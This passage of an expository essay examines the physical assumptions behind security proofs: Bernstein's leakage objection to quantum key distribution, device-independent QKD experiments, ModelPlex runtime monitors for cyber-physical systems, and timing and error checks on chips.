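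According to Maxwell's equations, a changing current disturbs the surrounding electromagnetic field, and this disturbance spreads at the speed of light. Bernstein imagines an attacker who records faint radio signals with a very large array of receivers and works out the key years later on better computers. The power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so an attacker ten times as far away needs roughly a hundred times the receiving area. Such an array would be expensive, but it is physically possible. Bernstein argues that metal shielding only scrambles the signal. He also appeals to the holographic principle, a conjecture about quantum gravity that a distant surface encodes everything that happens inside it.

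If every physical way of carrying out QKD leaks the key, no equipment can satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem would then be vacuous, like the theorems about a circuit that connects power directly to ground.

Bernstein has no experimental evidence that his attack would work, and he seems too pessimistic about solid metal. A 1-gigahertz radio wave shrinks by a factor of *e* in every 2 micrometres of copper, so a millimetre reduces its amplitude by a factor of about 10²¹⁰. The remaining wave still carries the information in classical physics, but in quantum theory its energy arrives in photons, and a wave that weak would practically never deliver one. However, the same millimetre of copper weakens a 50-hertz magnetic field by only about a tenth, and a real laboratory has openings for power cables and the fibre. Bernstein is right that the secrecy of the laboratories depends on engineering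 that the proofs leave out. He recommends estimating what an attack would cost and designing equipment to raise that cost, as people who protect ordinary chips already do.

### The field's reply

In *Are quantum cryptographic security claims vacuous?*, Renes and Renner (2020) concede that they would have no counterargument to this if classical laws such as Maxwell's equations governed the equipment. They reply that quantum theory makes leaks detectable.

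Suppose a trapped ion stores a bit as one of two states. The ion can also be in a superposition, a combination of both states that a suitable measurement identifies every time. If anything in the surroundings records the bit, the superposition turns into a random mixture, and that measurement gives the wrong answer half the time. An experimenter can therefore test the ion for leaks by preparing superpositions and checking that they survive.

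A general theorem extends this to whole computations. If a device carries out a reversible computation almost perfectly on every quantum input, its surroundings learn almost nothing about the input, whatever route the leak might have taken. Quantum error correction can make a computation as accurate as one likes, provided that the basic operations are accurate enough and their errors are nearly independent. Renes and Renner conclude that

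> laws AND physical protocol AND accurate control IMPLY secrecy

They still have to show that the laws of physics allow control this accurate. As evidence, they cite a 1995 design by Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller for an operation on trapped ions, and experiments that they call promising but not decisive. In 2024, researchers at Google strengthened the case by showing that more error correction made a quantum memory more reliable, as the theory predicts.

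The reply works as a consistency theorem for QKD. It gives good reason to think that quantum theory allows a laboratory that does not leak, so Bernstein's worst case is unlikely. It does not show that any existing laboratory is free of leaks. Taken literally, the argument requires Alice and Bob to process their data on a quantum computer. Renes and Renner say that simpler operations are enough for ordinary data, but those operations would still have to correct the errors that leaks cause, which the electronics in commercial equipment does not do. They also concede that leakage might be unavoidable in a future theory that includes gravity.

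### Testing devices without opening them

Many of the attacks on real equipment exploit the assumption that the devices work as specified. Device-independent protocols drop this assumption for the quantum devices, which Eve may even have built herself. The idea goes back to a 1991 protocol by Artur Ekert.

It depends on a game for two devices that cannot communicate. Each device receives a random bit, 0 or 1, and replies with a bit. They win if their replies match, unless both received a 1, in which case the replies must differ.

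Suppose the devices have fixed their replies in advance. Let the first reply *a*₀ to a 0 and *a*₁ to a 1, and let the second reply *b*₀ or *b*₁. To win every time they would need

> *a*₀ = *b*₀, *a*₀ = *b*₁, *a*₁ = *b*₀, and *a*₁ ≠ *b*₁

The three equations make all four replies equal, which contradicts the last condition. The devices can therefore win in at most three of the four cases, or 75% of the time. Choosing among several lists at random doesn't help, because no list does better than 75%.

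Devices that measure entangled particles, which share a joint quantum state, can win about 85% of the time, exceeding the 75% limit for lists prepared in advance. Such a limit is called a Bell inequality. Physicists usually report the score as *S* = 8 × (fraction of wins) − 4, so prepared lists cannot exceed *S* = 2, and quantum theory allows up to 2√2, or about 2.83.

If Eve knew all the replies in advance, they would amount to a prepared list, and the devices could not score above 2. A higher score therefore proves that the replies contain something she does not know. In 2007 Antonio Acín and colleagues derived how much:

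> Eve's uncertainty per bit ≥ 1 − *h*(½ + ½√(*S*²/4 − 1))

This is 0 when *S* is 2 and 1 bit when *S* is 2√2. The formula has no terms for photons, detectors or any other part of the devices, so a blinded detector needs no separate treatment, and Alice and Bob will see any drop in the score that blinding causes.

### What device independence still assumes

*Advances in device-independent quantum key distribution* (2022) and *Experimental quantum key distribution certified by Bell's theorem* (2021) set out what the proofs still need:

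- Quantum theory is correct.
- Alice and Bob choose the settings freely, meaning that the bits they feed to the devices are random and Eve cannot predict or influence them.
- No unauthorised signals leave the laboratories or pass between the devices.
- The ordinary computers that process the results work correctly and keep their secrets.
- Alice and Bob can authenticate their messages, which again takes a short starting key.

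None of these assumptions is optional. According to *Towards a realization of device-independent quantum key distribution* (2018), completely removing an assumption of this kind gives Eve a way to get the key. For example, if Eve knows the settings in advance, she can prepare lists that win every time. *Advances in Quantum Cryptography* (2019) points out that a device allowed to send signals could broadcast its results.

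The ban on signals still applies after the protocol ends. A malicious device could store an old key and leak it in a later run, perhaps through the messages that Alice and Bob exchange in public. Portmann and Renner describe the safe reuse of devices as an open problem. Until somebody solves it, a cautious user has to lock the devices away after making one key.

Bernstein's objection applies fully here, because the protocol removes the need to trust the detectors but still requires laboratories that do not leak. *Defining Security in Quantum Key Distribution* (2025), which covers conventional QKD, also assumes that nothing leaves the laboratories except what Alice and Bob deliberately send.

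Lost photons are another difficulty. A device that is allowed to fail sometimes can give no answer whenever its prepared answer would lose, and the remaining rounds will show an excellent score. To close this detection loophole, Alice and Bob have to count the unanswered rounds, so they can tolerate losing only a limited share of the photons. Scarani and Kurtsiefer put that share at about half for practical protocols, which would limit a direct fibre link to 16 kilometres even with perfect detectors. The record for a purely optical experiment was only 220 metres when Ishihara, Brendan and colleagues proposed ways to extend it in *Long-distance device-independent quantum key distribution with standard optics tools* (2025).

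### The experiments of 2026

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms*, avoided the problem of photon loss by storing the entanglement in atoms. Alice and Bob each hold one rubidium atom in a laser trap. Each atom has a small chance of emitting a photon towards a station in the middle. If the station detects a photon without revealing which atom emitted it, the atoms become entangled. If the photon is lost, they try again. The game starts only after a detection, when measuring the atoms always gives an answer.

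With 11 kilometres of fibre, they collected 1.208 million entangled pairs in 624 hours. The score was *S* = 2.61, and 2.85% of the key bits disagreed. By Acín's formula, Eve's uncertainty is about 0.60 bits per key bit, and correcting the errors uses up 0.19, which leaves 0.41. The yield per pair is lower because some pairs go into the Bell test and others have mismatched settings. Lu and colleagues calculate that it would be 0.275 bits with unlimited data. For the data they had, they estimate 0.112:

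> 1,208,000 × 0.112 ≈ 135,000 secure bits
>
> 135,000 ÷ (624 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 0.06 bits per second

That would be enough for more than 500 keys of 256 bits, or one every 71 minutes on average. But the rate of 0.112 bits per pair applies only to the whole 26-day run, since a shorter run gives weaker statistics and fewer secure bits per pair. It also assumes a failure probability of 10⁻⁵. Reducing that to 10⁻¹⁵ lowers the yield by only about a third, to 0.075 bits per pair.

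The rate was also positive at every distance they tried up to 100 kilometres, but only assuming unlimited data, so they have not shown that anyone could get a key at that distance in a reasonable time. *A building block of quantum repeaters for scalable quantum networks* (2026) describes similar results with trapped ions. That experiment took 400 hours to collect enough data for a key over 10 kilometres, and its rate assuming unlimited data was positive at 101 kilometres.

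In Lu and colleagues' experiment the fibre was on spools, and Alice, Bob and the middle station were all in one laboratory. In principle the speed of light could stop the devices from communicating during the game if they were far enough apart. But reading an atom took 5 milliseconds, and light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time. A faster method that the group has demonstrated takes 35 microseconds, so stations a little over 10 kilometres apart might be enough. Distance would not stop a device from sending its results to Eve afterwards. To prevent that, the experiment relies on shielding, including filters that pass less than one ten-millionth of the stray light that could reveal a setting or a result. So the security argument still includes a measured property of the equipment.

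In September, Meiers, Haen and colleagues (2026) reported a simpler arrangement in *An asymmetric atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km*. Only Alice has a trapped ion, and Bob measures the photon directly after it travels through 25 kilometres of spooled fibre. They found *S* = 2.75, well above the 2.362 that their protocol needs, and estimated 69 secure bits, again using a formula that assumes unlimited data.

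They do not claim to have made a device-independent key. They used the same data to choose the best time window and to calculate the score within it, which tends to make the result look better than it is. They also discarded 62% of the trials because the ion was not in one of the two states that count as answers. These discarded trials showed no sign of depending on the settings, but that check does not close the detection loophole.

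### Whether an ordinary chip could take such a test

A test like this would be very useful for the chip that guards the DNA synthesis machine. The buyer would feed the chip random inputs, calculate a score, and know the chip was sound without needing a transistor model or a microscope.

The Bell test works because entangled devices can produce correlations that no device with prepared replies can imitate. An ordinary chip does nothing that can't be imitated, so a chip with a dormant malicious circuit can give the same answers as a clean one to any list of test inputs.

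The Bell test also certifies a different property from the one the guard chip needs. A high score shows that Eve cannot predict the replies, which is what a key requires, but the guard chip must predictably refuse every sequence that is not on the list.

The exception is a part that has to be unpredictable. The altered random-number generator described earlier passed the standard tests, but no generator that works from a short list of possible keys could win the Bell game more than 75% of the time. The game needs entangled particles, however, so engineers would have to replace the suspect circuit with a quantum generator and isolate its two halves from each other and from Eve.

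Renes and Renner's test for leaks doesn't carry over to ordinary chips either. It checks whether superpositions survive, and they don't survive in a transistor circuit, where thousands of electrons carry each bit and constantly disturb their surroundings. The chip would fail the test even if nobody could read the traces those electrons leave.

For some tasks, people can check a chip's answers instead of the chip, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose to do with proofs from an untrusted AI. Checking answers is probably the closest ordinary computing comes to device independence. But a correct answer does not show that the chip leaked no secrets, and the computer that checks the answer must still be trusted. Device-independent QKD also requires trusted computers, because Alice and Bob calculate the score on ordinary chips.

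## Checking the model while the device runs

A Bell test checks quantum devices while they are in use, and engineers can do something similar for cars, robots and other moving machines. They first prove that a model of the machine is safe. While the machine runs, a small program keeps comparing measurements with the model and switches to a safe action if they disagree. André Platzer, Stefan Mitsch and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have taken this method furthest.

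### Programs that include equations of motion

A computer acts in separate steps, but the car it controls moves continuously. A model that combines the two is a hybrid system. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, writes such a model as a short program in which a line can be a differential equation. In his example of a bouncing ball, one line lets the ball move under gravity for any length of time, as long as it stays at or above the floor. The next line reverses its velocity if the ball has reached the floor, and then the program repeats.

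These programs can leave choices open. A line may say "pick any acceleration between −5 and 2", which covers every driver and every piece of control software that stays within those limits. Platzer's differential dynamic logic is a language for proving things about such programs. Its main statement is

> [program] *P*

which means that *P* is true after every possible run of the program. The related statement ⟨program⟩ *P* means that at least one possible run ends with *P* true.

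KeYmaera X, the proof assistant for this logic, has a core of under 2,000 lines of code, though it relies on other software for arithmetic. Researchers have used it to verify controllers for robots and trains, as well as ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

### A braking car

Suppose a car at position *x* is moving at speed *v* towards an obstacle at position *m*, and its brakes reduce its speed by *b* every second. It can stop in time if

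> *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*m* − *x*)

At 20 metres per second with *b* = 5 m/s², the left side is 400, so the car needs 40 metres.

The proof does not require solving the equations of motion. While the car brakes, *v* falls at the rate *b* and *x* grows at the rate *v*, so *v*² and 2*b*(*m* − *x*) both fall at the rate 2*bv*. The difference between them never changes, so the inequality stays true. Since *v*² cannot be negative, neither can *m* − *x*, so the car never passes the obstacle. Energy plays the same role in Omohundro's example of a weight on a spring.

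The controller also has to decide when to brake. If it reads its sensors every *ε* seconds and the car can accelerate by up to *A*, it may allow acceleration only when the car could still stop after the next reading:

> *vε* + ½*Aε*² + (*v* + *Aε*)²/2*b* ≤ *m* − *x*

With *A* = 2 m/s² and *ε* = 0.1 seconds, a car at 20 metres per second needs 42.8 metres. If it has less, the controller brakes. The first inequality holds at the start and every round of control and motion preserves it, so it holds after any number of rounds. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) proves a more general result for a published set of rules for self-driving cars, in which the obstacle is another car that may brake suddenly.

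On a wet road *b* might be only 4, and the car would then need 50 metres to stop. If it starts braking with 40 metres left, it reaches the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 40), or about 8.9 metres per second. The theorem is still valid, but it is about a car with better grip. Platzer remarks that changing the name of the bouncing-ball file to "car" and proving it again would not make any actual car safer.

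### A monitor derived by proof

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, work out what a machine has to measure to show that a theorem about its model still applies. ModelPlex tests whether the model allows each step from one measurement to the next. A monitor that checked only the safety condition, such as whether a water tank has overflowed, would give its warning too late.

In the logic, this test is the statement that some run of the program leads from the old values to the new ones. KeYmaera X cannot prove this in advance, because nobody has taken the measurements yet. It can, however, simplify the statement until only arithmetic is left, and that arithmetic is the monitor. For a car that is braking but has not yet stopped, it is

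> *v*⁺ = *v* − *bt*, and *x*⁺ = *x* + *vt* − ½*bt*², and 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *ε*

where *v*⁺ and *x*⁺ are the new speed and position after *t* seconds. The running machine puts in its measurements, which completes the proof for that step. Deriving the monitor this way also guards against forgotten conditions. In the water tank example, it is easy to overlook that the level has to be at least zero at both the beginning and the end of the step.

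The main theorem has this form:

> IF every run of the model from a permitted starting state is safe, AND the machine starts in such a state, AND every step passes the monitor, AND nothing that the model treats as fixed has changed, THEN the machine is safe at the latest measurement

The proof is short. If the model allows every step the machine has taken, then the machine's current state is one the model can reach. Every state the model can reach is safe, so the current state is safe.

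The model does not have to be right about causes. It can leave out worn brake pads and headwinds, because if they matter they will change the car's speed or position. For the quantities the machine measures, the monitor's test replaces the assumption that the model includes everything relevant. This is an advantage over the rules for memory in the row-hammer example, which needed another condition for each newly discovered effect.

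A ModelPlex theorem gives the conditions under which the guarantees of formal verification carry over to physical machines. Muzy (2026) complains in *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* that formal verification leaves these conditions unstated, which is true of a proof about a model alone.

The theorem covers only the moments of measurement. Any claim about the time between them, or about the next step, requires a limit on how far the real motion can depart from the model, and that limit has to be assumed. Mitsch and Platzer state that safety guarantees are impossible without it. The model also has to allow for some disturbance, since no real car matches an equation exactly. A model in which *b* can be anything from 4 to 5 would cover both dry and wet roads, but the controller would then always have to leave 50 metres.

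### Sensor errors and fallback actions

The method described so far assumes exact measurements. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends it to sensors that may be wrong by up to a known amount Δ. The controller must be safe for every true value within Δ of the reading, and the monitor tests whether at least one such value fits the model. If a distance sensor can be wrong by 2 metres and reads 42, the controller must drive as if only 40 metres were left.

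A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings can miss errors that accumulate. Suppose another aircraft flies at constant speed and a sensor measures that speed to within 0.1. Two correct readings can differ by 0.2, so the monitor would accept 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, even though no single speed is within 0.1 of both 0.5 and 0.8. Mitsch and Platzer solve this by keeping the range of values that fit all the readings so far. After the first two readings, that range is 0.55 to 0.6. The third implies a speed of at least 0.7, so the monitor rejects it. Their proofs still assume "non-faulty sensors", whose errors never exceed a bound Δ (0.1 in this example).

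When a monitor's check fails, the machine needs a fallback action such as braking. ModelPlex checks each command before it reaches the brakes or the motor, so it can replace an unsafe command before it causes harm. This protection works even if the commands come from a badly written program or a neural network.

Departures from the model's physics are harder to handle. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback keeps the system safe here too, but in their theorem the fallback starts from the last state that agreed with the model, and the motion then follows the model again. A real machine detects the departure one measurement later and cannot return to that earlier state. The 2016 version therefore adds a prediction monitor, which checks before each action that no departure within the assumed limit could make the next state unsafe.

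### A robot with a verified brake

The monitor is still a formula about real numbers, which a processor can only approximate. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs down to machine code. Its program calculates with ranges of numbers, as in the verified scientific computing that Omohundro recommends. A comparison can therefore be true, false or unknown, and the program treats "unknown" as a failure. A verified compiler produces the machine code.

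Experiments tested this approach on a small robot with a laser distance sensor and a top speed of 25 centimetres per second. The robot takes up to 0.22 seconds between decisions, so it may keep driving only if it is at least 25 × 0.22 = 5.5 centimetres from the nearest obstacle. It started 75 centimetres away. One controller drove sensibly, and another was designed to speed up near the obstacle. With the faulty controller, the fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it.

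The proofs assume that the sensor function returns the true state of the world. A safety margin allowed for the real sensor's errors of up to 3 centimetres, but the sensor detected obstacles only about 94% of the time, and the theorem does not cover obstacles that the sensor misses. Bohrer and colleagues also assume that the untrusted controller cannot alter the monitor's memory, but row-hammer breaks this kind of separation. Finally, the machine code is correct only if the processor carries out its instructions properly.

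### Violations that come too late or leave no trace

The car in the earlier example starts to brake 40 metres from an obstacle on a wet road. After 0.1 seconds its speed should be 19.5 metres per second, but it is 19.6, so a precise enough monitor detects the problem at the first reading. By then the car has 38 metres left and needs 48 to stop. The fallback is to brake, but the car is already braking, and it hits the obstacle at 8.9 metres per second.

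The monitor could not have warned earlier using the same measurements, because the car's speed and position don't depend on *b* while it cruises. Even gentle braking does not show how much grip the tyres would have in an emergency. A monitor can test only the parts of a model that describe what the machine is currently doing, and the car rarely brakes in an emergency.

Some kinds of harm never affect the measured quantities. If a robot is carrying a leaking container, its position and speed may still match the model perfectly. The designers have to think of the leak before they can add a sensor for it, so checking the model while the device runs doesn't make it easier to support the premise that no relevant unmeasured quantity has been left out.

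### Sensors need models too

A monitor relies on sensors, which are themselves physical devices that work as intended only in some range of conditions. Any second sensor used to check the first would need checking too. Tegmark and Omohundro include "provably valid sensors" among their unsolved problems. They suggest comparing several sensors, because someone might hack a single video camera. They also want a formal way to measure and increase the reliability of the readings, and cryptographic signatures to certify the state of a physical system.

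Comparing sensors helps most when they work in different ways. Many cars measure speed from the rotation of their wheels. If all four wheels slip on a wet road, all four sensors understate the speed. Their readings can match each other and *b* = 5 while the car is decelerating at only 4. A radar that measures the distance to the obstacle would give a different result.

Signatures can show that a reading came from a particular device and that nobody has changed it since, but they can't stop an attacker from holding a heater against a thermometer or a photograph in front of a camera.

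A proof about a sensor always leaves some assumption about it unproven, so "provably valid" is too strong a claim. Monitoring can still be useful despite this regress, because the assumptions can get simpler at each stage. Testing whether a thermometer is accurate to within one degree between 0 and 100 °C is much easier than testing whether a processor will give the right answer to every input at every temperature. Tegmark and Omohundro's more modest aim of quantifying reliability seems right.

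### Monitors on a chip

Chips already contain monitors like this, although most don't come from proofs. Memory with error correction typically stores 8 extra bits with each 64-bit word, and only one in 256 of the possible 72-bit patterns is valid. Every read therefore tests whether the cells have kept the values written to them, whatever might have changed them. The test is imperfect because the code also accepts and "corrects" any pattern one bit away from a valid one. Valid and correctable patterns make up 73 in every 256, so a completely scrambled word has about a 29% chance of passing.

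Timing sensors check whether signals arrive before the clock rises. In a design called Razor, which researchers at the University of Michigan published in 2003, a second storage circuit copies the same signal slightly later than the flip-flop does, and the chip repeats the step if the copies differ. Suppose the second copy is made at 1,100 picoseconds in the earlier example, where the path takes 900 picoseconds and the clock period is 1,000 picoseconds. If the path slows by 12%, the signal arrives at 1,008 picoseconds, so only the second copy is right and the chip detects the error. If the path slows by 25%, the signal arrives at 1,125 picoseconds, so both copies are wrong in the same way and the chip misses the error. A late signal can also make the flip-flop metastable.

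Other chips include a replica path that is slightly slower than any real one. A replica that takes 950 picoseconds fails when the chip slows by about 5%, while the real path fails only at about 11%, so the chip gets a warning before the real path fails. This works if both paths slow down together. A defect or a laser beam that affects only the real path can make it fail without warning.

ModelPlex itself would not scale to the voltages in a chip. It needs to measure every quantity that the model changes, or at least bound its value. None of the five case studies in Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper has more than 15 variables, while a processor has billions of wires whose voltages change within picoseconds. A sensor on every wire would slow the signals and need extra wiring.

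Chips have one large advantage over cars because they can often repeat a computation or delay its result. The chip that guards a DNA synthesis machine could hold each sequence until a separate circuit had compared it with the permitted list and the timing and memory checks had found no error. The comparing circuit could be small, which would make it easier to verify and to inspect under a microscope. The fallback would be to do nothing, which is always safe here. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that an attacker who can set off the sensors can use such protective shutdowns to disable the device.

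The chip's power consumption can leak its secret key while every check passes. Delaying the output does not prevent this, and stopping the chip afterwards would not make the key secret again.
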